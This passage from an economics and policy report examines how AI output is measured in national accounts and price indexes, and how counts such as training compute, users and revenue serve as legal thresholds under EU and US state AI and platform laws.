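| Third | 0 | $220 million | $220 million |

In the first year, measured output per worker falls by 5%, although the staff produce as much as before. In the third year it rises by 13%, while the fuller measure grows by 7%. Official figures therefore understate growth while the firm is building the new process and overstate it when the process starts to raise output. Because the firm has no new asset on its books, statisticians wrongly attribute the third-year rise to unexplained efficiency.

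The AI costs the insurer $1,200 a day, or about $300,000 over 250 working days. The redesign costs more than 30 times as much, and no count of tokens, chips or AI revenue would include it.

The J-curve fits the current evidence, but so do other explanations. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and attributes the recent pickup in American productivity to causes that predate generative AI. One would expect small effects if firms were still reorganising, but also if AI weren't helping them much. Surveys could help to distinguish these explanations by asking firms how many staff hours they spend redesigning work around AI.

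### What the 2025 edition changes

The UN Statistical Commission approved a new edition of the System of National Accounts in March 2025. The new edition lists AI as a separate item within computer software, as Strassner describes in *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*. This doesn't raise GDP, because software already counts as investment, but a country can now report how much of its software investment is AI.

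The definition covers programs that can recognise, reason, communicate and predict in ways that simulate human abilities. The insurer's fraud detector recognises unusual claims and predicts which are false, but it doesn't communicate in any ordinary sense, so two statistical offices could reasonably classify it differently.

Most payments for AI will also fall outside the new item. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, explains which payments count as investment. A software licence of a year or more is an asset of the firm that holds it, even if the software runs in the cloud. Some long contracts for dedicated cloud hardware also count as investment by the customer, but paying for a model by the token does not. If the insurer switched from a two-year licence for claims software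 to an agent that charges by use, its recorded AI investment would fall to zero while its use of AI might grow.

The other large change is that the new edition counts data as an asset. The 2008 edition counted a database but not the information in it, according to Singh (2025). Few firms sell their data, so there is seldom a market price. The SNA therefore recommends valuing data at the sum of its production costs, including wages, purchased inputs and wear on equipment, plus a mark-up for firms that sell in markets.

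Suppose the insurer spent $5 million recording and organising ten years of claims. Under this method, its data are worth about $5 million, less depreciation, whether or not any model can learn from them. Coyle and Poquiz point out that better models make the same data more valuable, so the value of the input depends on the value of the output. Valuing data at cost avoids this circularity but leaves out the effect of better models, so the resulting figure is a fair measure of what firms spend on collecting data but a poor guide to what the data can do.

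Countries are supposed to apply the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA) in 2029 or 2030. Harper and Bese Goksu (2025), in *Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7*, expect EU members to start in 2029 and acknowledge that some countries have yet to adopt the 2008 edition and will need more help. Sanchez-Munez (2026), in *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7*, presented the same dates for the International Monetary Fund in January 2026. So most governments won't have an official figure for AI software investment before the end of the decade, unless they publish experimental estimates first, as Harper and Bese Goksu suggest they could.

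### From money to quantities

A deflator is a price index that turns money into a quantity:

growth in quantity = growth in spending ÷ change in price

The insurer's daily spending on AI rose 20-fold while the price of a million tokens fell from $10 to $2, or 0.2 times its old level, so the quantity grew 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100-fold. This necessarily matches the growth in the token count, because the price is per token.

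The 100-fold figure is the growth in real use only if a token in year 2 is as good as one in year 1. If a newer model gets twice as much done with each token, the price of a fixed amount of work has fallen from $10 to $1, and real use has grown 200-fold. If instead half of the agents' tokens are used for rereading files and for failed attempts, the price of that work has fallen only to $4, and real use has grown 50-fold. Correcting for such changes in the work done per token is called quality adjustment.

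Statistical offices usually adjust for quality in one of two ways. In the matched-model method, they follow the price of an identical product over time and ignore new products until they have two prices for them. In the hedonic method, they estimate what buyers pay for each characteristic of a product, such as a computer's memory or speed, and remove the part of a price change that reflects better characteristics. In an American example from the economics blog Conversable Economist, the price of a computer with the characteristics of a standard 2005 model had fallen by three-quarters by 2018, but few people paid that much less because they bought better computers.

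Errors in a deflator can last for years. The economist Jerry Hausman showed in 1999 that American statisticians had overstated the rise in telephone prices by about 2.3 percentage points a year, because they were slow to include mobile phones.

Official deflators for AI barely exist. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), all of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), write in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that the BEA uses general price indexes for chips, software and computer services, and would probably need private data to follow AI prices. If a statistical office deflated the insurer's bill with a software index that fell 2%, it would find that AI use had grown slightly more than 20-fold.

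### Korinek and McKelvey's estimate

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) is the boldest attempt to apply quality adjustment to AI. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of a company in the industry the paper measures. Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. They wrote the paper in their own names.

One estimate of spending on AI computing starts from projections of how much electricity American AI data centres use. For a given mix of chips, computing work rises in line with power, so the projections can be used to work out how many hours each type of chip ran. Multiplying those hours by the lowest contract rent for each type gives spending of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The same hours also give the physical amount of computing, in H100-equivalents.

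They then split computing equally between inference and research, which includes training. Almost nobody outside the companies knows the true split, and the researchers relied on anecdotal accounts.

One estimate of inference prices is based on the cheapest model on OpenRouter at each level of performance, with the price at each level followed from month to month. The price per token fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But models' answers to test questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 shows that a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much inference of the same quality, a price fall of 94% a year. Quality-adjusted price falls of 20% to 30% a year are unusually large in official statistics, even for fast-moving products such as chips.

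The adjustment for training uses an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. With this adjustment, training grew nearly 9-fold a year, while inference grew 39-fold.

| Growth over the year, United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 145% | 142% |
| Physical amount of computing | 212% | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted AI production | 2,290% | 2,271% |

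Chips became cheaper per unit of computing, so computing grew faster than spending. The much larger jump from the second row to the third comes from the two quality adjustments.

Even the first row is uncertain. Korinek and McKelvey's alternative estimate, based on worldwide chip sales, shows spending growing by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025. Some of the difference arises because their main series covers only the United States. They also held the rent of each chip constant, so the series doesn't reflect changes in rents.

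The growth rate in the third row depends heavily on the assumption that computing is split equally between inference and training. If inference took a quarter of computing, the same method would give growth of roughly 1,500% a year, and if it took three-quarters, about 3,000%. Growth is enormous in either case, but a range that wide is a problem for an official series.

### AI GDP

Most firms buy AI to produce something else, so most AI is intermediate consumption. If statisticians find that AI prices fell faster than previously estimated, they revise up both the AI company's real output and the real purchases of its customers, such as an insurer, by the same amount. These revisions cancel out in GDP, except where the AI is sold to households, counted as investment or exported.

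Korinek and McKelvey wanted a measure in which this activity doesn't disappear. They imagine that every AI data centre and laboratory sits on an island that trades with the rest of the economy. The island sells AI services and builds up its stock of models, and it has to import electricity and human labour. Its GDP is what it makes minus what it imports:

AI GDP = training + AI services − electricity − labour

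For 2025 this comes to 109.6 + 164.4 − 11.9 − 11.3, or about $251 billion, close to the yearly revenue of American passenger airlines. Chips and buildings cancel out because they count as both imports and investment for the island in the same year.

Korinek and McKelvey calculated the $164 billion for services by multiplying the estimated cost of inference computing by 1.5 to allow for a profit margin, rather than using company-reported revenue. Their figure includes free use, which a revenue count misses, but it may also include a company's use of its own models. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide revenue from AI applications, models, tools and cloud services at about $72 billion in 2025, or $206 billion with the AI features that sellers add to older software.

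After quality adjustment, AI GDP grew by 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025, faster than AI production because imports grew more slowly. In 2023 prices, it rose from $42 billion to $31 trillion in two years, about the size of the American economy. The $31 trillion cannot be taken literally, because it is what 2025's AI would have cost at 2023's prices, and nobody would have bought it at those prices.

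That figure shows the main weakness of the quality measure, which treats a model with a given test score as worth the same to a customer whatever it is used for. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain and that people often use a powerful model for a simple task. Conversable Economist adds that extra capability may be worth less and less beyond a certain point. The insurer's clerks, for example, might benefit greatly from a model that can read a claim but gain nothing more from one that can also prove theorems.

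Korinek and McKelvey reply that even if they overstate the quality gains somewhat, growth would remain extraordinary. This is a reasonable defence of the direction of their estimate, but the exact rate is much less certain. If prices fell by 80% instead of 94%, the estimated growth of inference in 2025 would drop from 39-fold to about 12-fold.

They don't claim that official GDP is badly wrong today. As an upper bound, they estimate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed straight into final products. They also accept earlier findings that mismeasurement of the internet and computers was too small to explain the productivity slowdown. They think AI could eventually be different because it may replace human labour. Computers mostly made people more productive, so their effect on output was limited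 by the number of people using them.

### A price fall of 38.5% instead of 94%

Bontadini and colleagues built a price index for AI and found a much smaller fall. For each of 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026, they averaged the launch prices of input and output tokens and divided the result by the model's score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Prices adjusted this way fell 38.5% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 56%, compared with 24.5% a year without the adjustment.

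Both papers adjust token prices for test performance, but AI that cost $100 would cost 36 cents two years later by Korinek and McKelvey's index and $38 by Bontadini and colleagues' index. Much of the gap comes from which models they price. Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest way to get a fixed level of performance, so their index shows the savings of a customer who accepts last year's quality and always switches to the cheapest seller. Bontadini and colleagues follow leading models at launch, which is closer to what a customer pays to stay up to date. They left the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 out of the trend because its very low price was a one-off shock, but cheap new models like it are one reason Korinek and McKelvey's index falls so fast.

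The NBER paper's use of the score is also open to question. Dividing by it implies that a model scoring 150 gives 15% more than one scoring 130. The scale's starting point is a convention, and moving it would change the measured price fall.

Adjusting the insurer's 20-fold rise in spending with the NBER index gives about 33-fold growth in real use, while Korinek and McKelvey's index gives more than 300-fold. The insurer's token count grew 100-fold. An official agency would have to justify its choice of figure to people whose taxes or power station plans depend on it.

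Bontadini and colleagues doubt that the hedonic method can resolve the question. It needs a stable list of characteristics, but AI models often improve through new designs that change which characteristics matter. For agents, they suggest pricing the completed task. One of the insurer's jobs uses 400,000 tokens and costs 80 cents. If the agent settles 80% of the claims it starts, each settled claim costs $1. If next year a job costs 60 cents and the agent settles 90%, each settled claim costs 67 cents, a third less. This kind of index doesn't require a general test of intelligence, but someone has to record which claims the agent actually settled.

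The paper also shows how the accounts can attribute AI to the wrong industries. Chips and models appear as capital in the industries that own them, so an insurer or a hospital that rents AI seems to have none. The total is roughly right, but AI's spread to other industries is hard to see. When the researchers added cloud payments back to the industries that made them, the share of income going to digital capital outside the software industry rose appreciably. They couldn't separate AI from ordinary cloud storage, so this is only weak evidence that AI itself has spread.

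### Satellite accounts

A satellite account lets a statistical office work on such questions without changing GDP. Highfill and colleagues describe three steps. The office chooses which products belong to the field, estimates what share of each product belongs to it, and uses its tables of who makes and buys what to calculate how much the field contributes to GDP and jobs. The BEA has done this for outdoor recreation and the marine economy, which came to 1.8% of American GDP in 2022.

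The second step is the hard one for AI. The BEA's tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have no product category for AI alone. Highfill and colleagues suggest filling the gap with chip companies' financial reports, commercial data and the number of people in AI-related jobs. In 2019 an official survey of business research asked about AI, and 2,590 companies reported spending on it, but later surveys haven't asked consistently. New questions on official surveys would take many years to produce usable data.

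Both the United States and the United Kingdom are now working on AI accounts. Arora (2026), the BEA's director, promised in June to publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy during the year. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* sets out a plan by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) that starts with a list of products relevant to AI. These accounts measure the production of AI, so they will provide a lot of information about data centres but little about how many clerks use a chatbot. Brookings proposes going further, with separate entries for AI capital and AI services.

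A satellite account would be a good place for quality-adjusted figures, provided that the raw figures appear beside them. Korinek and McKelvey's results are useful partly because they publish spending, physical computing and adjusted output separately. A reader who distrusts the test scores can still use the physical computing figures, which show that American AI computing tripled in a year. For AI use, the equivalent would be to publish revenue, tokens by type, and then the office's preferred price index. If researchers later find a better index, they can recalculate the whole series from the raw numbers.

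Definitions will change too, and agencies have long experience of handling that. When a country adopts a new SNA, its statisticians recalculate earlier years under the new rules so that the change doesn't look like growth. The strategy for the 2025 edition also promises tables for converting between the old and new categories.

AI counts are harder to repair afterwards because nobody can go back and ask firms a different question, as the jump after the American survey's rewording showed. Statistical offices therefore have to count under both the old and new definitions for a while. Suppose an office leaves cached tokens, the repeated text that models can reread with little computation, out of its national total. In the month of the change, the old total is 500 trillion and the new one is 100 trillion. Dividing all the earlier figures by five to join the two series would be wrong if agents,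 which do most of the rereading, were rare two years ago, because the old total might then have been only twice the new one. With a year or more of overlap, statisticians could see whether the ratio was changing. They should mark the break on the chart in any case.

Research and development followed a similar route into American GDP. The BEA published experimental satellite accounts for it from 2006, which opened the methods to criticism, and made it part of GDP in 2013. Spending that grew by 142% a year, as AI computing did in 2025, would be nearly 500 times as large after seven years.

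## Thresholds that set off legal duties

A count can be good enough for an official statistical series but unfit for a trigger, a threshold that sets off a legal duty or a review. Statisticians can correct a price index years after publishing it. A regulator has much less freedom to correct a trigger, because a company that has already hired auditors and opened its data to researchers doesn't get its money back when somebody revises the count.

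The argument for using a count as a trigger has four premises:

1. Harm grows with the count, or is at least much more likely above the threshold than below it.
2. The regulator can see the count before the harm happens.
3. Companies can't move the count cheaply without moving the harm too.
4. Lawmakers can justify the level they chose.

A speed limit meets all four premises. Faster cars do more damage, a camera can measure speed before anyone crashes, a driver can't lower the reading without slowing down, and accident records show roughly where the risk climbs. If the premises hold for an AI count, a regulator can impose duties without first proving that a particular company is dangerous. If one of them fails, the duties fall on the wrong companies or arrive late.

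### Thresholds already in law

| Law | What it counts | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Operations used to train a model | 10²⁵ | The law presumes systemic risk, and the developer can contest this |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users in the EU | 10,000 | The law presumes wide reach, one of seven criteria the Commission weighs |
| EU Digital Services Act | Average monthly users in the EU | 45 million | The Commission can designate the service, which brings extra duties |
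| California | Training operations, and the developer's yearly revenue | 10²⁶, and $500 million | Safety duties apply, with heavier ones for developers above both thresholds |
| New York | The same | The same | Similar duties apply from January 2027 |

In California, the duties depend only on numerical thresholds. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those that, together with their affiliates, also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, but the governor negotiated amendments that replaced this with California's revenue test.

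Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. The developer can still argue from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, leaves more to officials, because its extra duties start only after the European Commission adopts a decision about the service.

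### Training operations

Training compute is easy to observe because a developer has to book its chips in advance, so it knows the number before the model exists. At an H100's peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1,000 chips need 116 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs about $5.6 million, and more in practice because chips rarely run at peak speed. Many companies can afford this. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

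The link between training compute and harm is weak, as EU lawmakers recognized. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

Whether the threshold of 10²⁵ operations should now go up or down depends on which danger it is meant to catch. Under the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. These now use far more than 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 50 times the threshold. The threshold is therefore too low by the Act's definition, because it brings in models well behind the leaders. But if the danger is that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, it doesn't depend on whether stronger models exist. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by about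 two-thirds a year, according to the estimate that Korinek and McKelvey used. What took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would then take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, so a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability is now about 27 times too high. Raising it would free developers of weaker models from duties, but would also let through more models that are dangerous in this way.

Developers can also gain capability without adding to their counted training compute. They can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, or let a model write out longer reasoning before it answers, which uses compute after training. *Recital 111* covers part of this by including the compute spent on synthetic data and fine-tuning. It doesn't cover a company that trains on a competitor's published answers, since the competitor did most of the computing.

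Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The threshold therefore works as a first filter, which is about as much as the evidence for it supports. The weakness is in how the rules are kept up to date. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year but planned to set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

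### Business users and revenue

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria, including the size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of registered end-users. Only the criterion for reach has a numerical threshold. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users.

On a literal reading, the threshold depends on availability, so a cloud company with 10,000 business customers in the EU brings a model over it on the day it adds the model to its catalogue, even if nobody uses the model. An open-weight model that firms download without registering may have no registered business users. The number of end-users would track harm better, but no threshold has been set for it. In its study of reach, the Joint Research Centre proposed ways of counting end-users and expected a threshold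 in the millions.

Revenue doesn't track harm either, but the American states use it to spare small companies the cost of compliance. It suits that purpose because companies already record it in their accounts. Companies such as Google and Meta far exceed the $500 million threshold from advertising alone. A young developer with one very capable model would escape the heavier duties in both states until its revenue passed the threshold.

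Accounting choices could matter near the threshold. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's models, all through cloud partners that keep 20%. The developer has $600 million in revenue if it books the full sales and $480 million if it books only its own share, as OpenAI does for certain partner sales. California's law refers to gross revenues, which may mean the larger figure, but a company could dispute that reading at length.

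### Forty-five million users

*Chapter 3* of the Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the risks they create for society, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue.

The threshold represents about 10% of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5%. The European Commission's *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) concluded that the threshold was well calibrated, citing as its main evidence that the rule had quickly caught two fast-growing online marketplaces, Temu and Shein. That is evidence of the rule's speed, but it doesn't show that a service with 50 million users does much more harm than one with 40 million.

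Amazon argued that the EU rule singling out platforms by their number of users violated its freedom to conduct a business, among other rights. The EU's General Court rejected this in November 2025 and found the distinction "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate", according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Amazon's action against the Commission's decision designating the platform Amazon Store* (2025). Lawmakers can therefore choose a round number without showing that it is the best one, as long as the count has a sensible connection to the harm.

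Companies have some influence over the count. Platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months, and the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains whom to include. Someone who scrolls past a marketplace listing counts, even if they don't log in or buy anything. Companies should avoid counting people twice where possible, but they needn't track anyone to do so, and they may leave out bots they can identify.

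The guidance isn't binding. Garot notes in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that the General Court accepted minimum visits of 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. Roblox, a gaming platform, declared 46.6 million users, only 3.6% above the threshold. A service that close could plausibly fall below it by counting only longer visits. The court was not very concerned about overcounting, since the exact number doesn't matter once a service is over the threshold, but found that undercounting would defeat the law's purpose.

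The Commission also uses the count to divide the cost of supervision among the companies. It relied on estimates from two market-research companies, SensorTower and Similarweb (*TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025). The General Court allowed such estimates but annulled the fees for TikTok and Meta because the Commission should have set the counting method in separate legislation. The court left the fees in place temporarily and gave the Commission a year to adopt that legislation. The Commission appealed, and Brandstätter still found no clear method in August 2026 (*EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, 2026). She wrote that the method could decide whether smaller services and those that mix several functions cross the threshold.

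### ChatGPT, from October 2025 to August 2026

ChatGPT was the first chatbot to be measured against the 45 million user threshold, and there was no doubt about its user count. OpenAI publishes EU user numbers for ChatGPT's web search feature.

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 times |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 times |
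| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 times |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 times |

The six months before the first row averaged only 11.2 million, according to Search Engine Land. The latest number comes from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

According to Euronews (2025), OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure in October 2025, and the Commission confirmed that it had begun an assessment. *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (Stieffatre, 2026) reports that on 2 February 2026 the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told members of the European Parliament that she aimed to finish in the first quarter. On 31 August, five months after that deadline, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a category that until then had contained only Google Search and Bing.

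The same process can be fast. Shein declared 108 million users in February 2024, 2.4 times the threshold, and the Commission designated it two months later. Shein was clearly a marketplace. The threshold applies only to online platforms and online search engines, and lawmakers wrote those definitions before ChatGPT existed.

ChatGPT doesn't fit well as either a search engine or a platform under the law. The law defines a search engine as a service that takes a query and returns results from, in principle, all websites, but ChatGPT often answers without consulting any. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that ChatGPT qualified as a search engine anyway, because the law allows results "in any format". According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, calling ChatGPT a platform would have awkwardly implied that its answers were somebody else's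 content, because platforms have limited liability for what their users post.

These difficulties are real, but they explain less of the delay than they seem to. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and the Commission had treated ChatGPT as a search engine for the law's general duties since 2024. The Commission may have wanted a decision that would survive in court. The United States was also threatening trade measures over the EU's digital rules, though no public evidence shows that this slowed the decision.

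The ten months were also only part of the wait. Each published number is a six-month average, which lags behind a fast-growing service. An average for October to March roughly reflects use at New Year, and one for April to September roughly reflects use at the start of July. Between those two points, ChatGPT search nearly tripled from just under the threshold of 45 million monthly users, so it probably passed the threshold in January or February 2025. The published number passed it some eight months later. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the company four months to comply, until January 2027, nearly two years after the real crossing. Enforcement takes longer still. Temu's first fine came two years after its designation.

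A fixed deadline would shorten the part of the process that officials control. Under the Digital Markets Act, a related EU competition law, the Commission has 45 working days to decide after a company supplies complete information. Lawmakers could also start the duties when the published number crosses the threshold and let the company dispute its category afterwards. If the company turned out to be right, it would have paid to comply with duties that didn't apply to it. Verfassungsblog cites estimates of $150 million to €260 million for one large platform to comply with the law.

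### What 159.1 million leaves out

The number covers people who used ChatGPT to search. Vermeulen and Lemoine call them "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU users, and OpenAI doesn't have to publish a count of the rest. The number also excludes people who use OpenAI's models through other companies' products.

A service's legal category affects how many users it must count. A platform must count everyone who sees the content it hosts, and the Commission's guidance for marketplaces goes further by including every visitor to a shop that shows its own goods and other sellers' goods on the same pages. A search engine counts only people who submit a query and see indexed results. ChatGPT handles searches and ordinary conversations in the same box, so the marketplace rule would probably have produced a much larger number.

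This did not affect whether ChatGPT crossed the threshold, but it may affect what the duties cover. The Next Web gives the example of a local election, where asking ChatGPT for the candidates' names should fall under the law but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, said that emotional dependence on the chatbot and manipulative design fall outside its strongest duties.

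Vermeulen and Lemoine are more hopeful, although they say it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right. In their reading, the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and the law requires a company to assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function. In its notice, the Commission also claims powers to investigate such systems. OpenAI's first risk assessment should show how the company interprets this duty, and the Commission will have to decide whether to accept that interpretation.

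### Harms of scale and harms of capability

Some harms come from what one person can do with a very capable model, and others from slight effects on many people. The Next Web reports that guidance under the AI Act concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, autonomous hacking and loss of control over models. Most of these need a capable model but very few users. Emotional dependence can develop without expert knowledge of weapons or a record amount of training compute, but it takes a lot of conversations.

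A hypothetical calculation shows why common, less severe harms and rare, catastrophic ones need different triggers. Suppose a chatbot worsens the loneliness of one user in 1,000. With 10,000 users it harms 10 people, and with 45 million it harms 45,000. A threshold on users makes sense here, because small services harm few people and the regulator can ignore them. Suppose instead that one user in 10 million would use a model to attempt an attack that could kill thousands, and would succeed only with its help. With 45 million users, the expected number of such attacks is 4.5. This risk also grows with the number of users, but several attacks may already have happened by the time the count crosses the threshold.

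When a harm grows with the number of users, a count of users is the natural trigger for legal duties, provided it covers the activity that causes the harm. If the concern is dependence, governments should count the people who chat with the system, perhaps with a lower threshold for minors. The EU Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users was designed for exposure to content, and the number of people who use ChatGPT for search is a poor measure of how many use it as a companion.

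When the potential harm comes from what a model can do, the threshold has to trigger duties before release. Training compute can serve as a crude filter at that stage. Tests of the model's capabilities are more direct, and *Recital 111* recommends adding them. But developers usually run these tests themselves, and a developer that wants to stay below a threshold can make little effort to bring out the model's abilities. Compute has the advantage that invoices for chips and electricity are difficult to fake.

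Counts of customers and sales leave out models used only inside a company, including the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research before placing them on the market. California's law goes further by also requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

### Tokens, agent-hours and inference compute

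No law in the table uses a measure of how much AI is running. The three candidates each fail at least one premise, but in different ways.

Token counts are available within hours because providers log them for billing, but they would make a poor legal threshold. Harm doesn't reliably grow with tokens, since failed attempts and reread text also add to the count. A provider could lower its count without changing its service by leaving out cached tokens or switching to a tokeniser that cuts text into larger pieces. Lawmakers also couldn't justify a particular threshold, because nobody knows what harm to expect at 1 trillion tokens a day. If tokens per task keep rising, that number will represent fewer tasks by the time a court rules on it.

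Agent-hours are a better measure when the concern is that more agents are working than people can supervise. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. A rule that started a review at 100,000 agent-hours on one project would have applied after about ten hours, with more than three days of work still to come. The related Euler result took only about 5,000 agent-hours, so the same rule would have missed it. The same work also takes fewer agent-hours as agents get faster. A regulator could reduce this problem by counting the agents running at the same time, which is the number supervisors have to cope with, but that count would not distinguish 10,000 agents sorting invoices from 10,000 doing AI research, which is a very different risk.

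Inference compute is the hardest of the three to hide because it uses chips and power. It would suit rules about electricity, where the harm is proportional to the compute used. As a measure of harm to users, it has the same problem as tokens. A provider that halves the compute per answer halves its count even if it serves the same people.

These objections are strongest against triggers that impose heavy duties. A false alarm does much less harm when it leads only to a review or a duty to report, so a rough count may be good enough there. For instance, a lab that used a large share of its compute on its own agents might have to explain to a regulator what they were working on and who was supervising them.

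### Who reports, and who checks

The company that runs the model should report, whether or not it developed the model, because it has the logs. The Joint Research Centre's proposal takes the same approach to reporting reach. For customers' use of tokens or agents, the reporting company would usually be the model provider or a cloud company. For internal use, it would be the lab itself, and the regulator would have no outside party to ask.

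When a customer pays for an AI system, both the customer and the provider have a record of the transaction. Tax offices already check value-added tax by comparing the seller's invoice with the buyer's. A regulator could likewise compare the tokens a provider reports for its largest customers with the bills those customers received. The provider would then need those customers' help to under-report their use.

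Computing capacity gives a weaker check. One of Epoch AI's racks produces about 35 billion output tokens a day, so a provider that reports 10 trillion a day would need at least 290 racks. If it has only 100, the report is too high. If it has 3,000, the regulator can't conclude that the report is too low, because the requests may be long, which can cut a rack's output by a factor of 40, or the chips may be busy with training. The check mostly catches companies that report too much, but those near a threshold have a reason to report too little.

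Free use leaves no invoices, so the regulator needs outside estimates or inspectors. The Commission's use of market-research companies is a reasonable model, though it should publish the method first. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission lists companies' own user numbers without having assessed how they calculated them. This hardly matters for ChatGPT, which is at 3.5 times the threshold, but it could matter a great deal for Roblox.

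### Splitting a service to stay below

The insurer could get below a threshold by dividing work between two providers. A company could also spread its users over four versions of a model or sell through several subsidiaries. The remedy depends on what the company splits.

A law can count a whole corporate group together, including subsidiaries, as California does for revenue. When a customer splits its use between providers, the regulator needs a common identifier, such as a company registration number, to add the customer's accounts together. The regulator can count a service as a whole, or treat all versions derived from the same original as one model. Otherwise, a developer that replaces its model every few months would keep restarting its count from zero.

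The Digital Markets Act has a general rule that a company may not divide its services, by contract or by technical means, to get around the thresholds. A general rule helps because nobody can list every method in advance, but the regulator has to show why the company split its services. That can be difficult, because an insurer, for example, can usually give a decent reason for having two suppliers.

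The law itself splits some services. When the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026, the designation covered Channels, its public broadcasting feature with 51.7 million users, but not private messages. A company could use such boundaries to keep each of its services below 45 million users by launching new features as separate services with their own counts, even if together they had 100 million users. Counting people who use any of the company's AI services would prevent this, but it would require linking accounts across services, which EU law doesn't oblige companies to do.

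Services can also hover around a threshold. Under the Digital Services Act, a company has to stay below 45 million users for a year before the Commission can end the designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026), so a brief dip doesn't free the company from its duties. A threshold on tokens or agent-hours would need a similar rule, and probably an averaging period longer than a month, since an agent project can start and finish within a week. But a longer average also delays the point at which a service crosses the threshold, as it did for ChatGPT search. The law could reduce this conflict by starting the duties after one month above the threshold and ending them after twelve months below it.

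## Indicators that give early warning

ChatGPT's search feature probably passed the EU threshold of 45 million monthly users about eight months before the published number did. A regulator can accept that delay when imposing a legal duty, but a warning that comes eight months late is no use. An indicator's lead time is the time between its movement and the later change it is meant to warn of.

An indicator with a good lead time can still miss an event or raise a false alarm. Making it more sensitive reduces the misses but increases the false alarms.

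### Eleven alarms, three of them real

Suppose a labour ministry measures AI use in 20 sectors each quarter for a year, which gives 80 sector-quarters. It raises an alarm whenever AI use in a sector jumps. The ministry has defined a shock in advance as a sharp fall in the sector's hiring within a year, and a shock follows 4 of the 80 sector-quarters. The indicator detects 75% of the shocks, and it also gives an alarm in 10% of the sector-quarters that no shock follows.

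| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock follows | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| No shock follows | about 8 | about 68 | 76 |
| Total | about 11 | about 69 | 80 |

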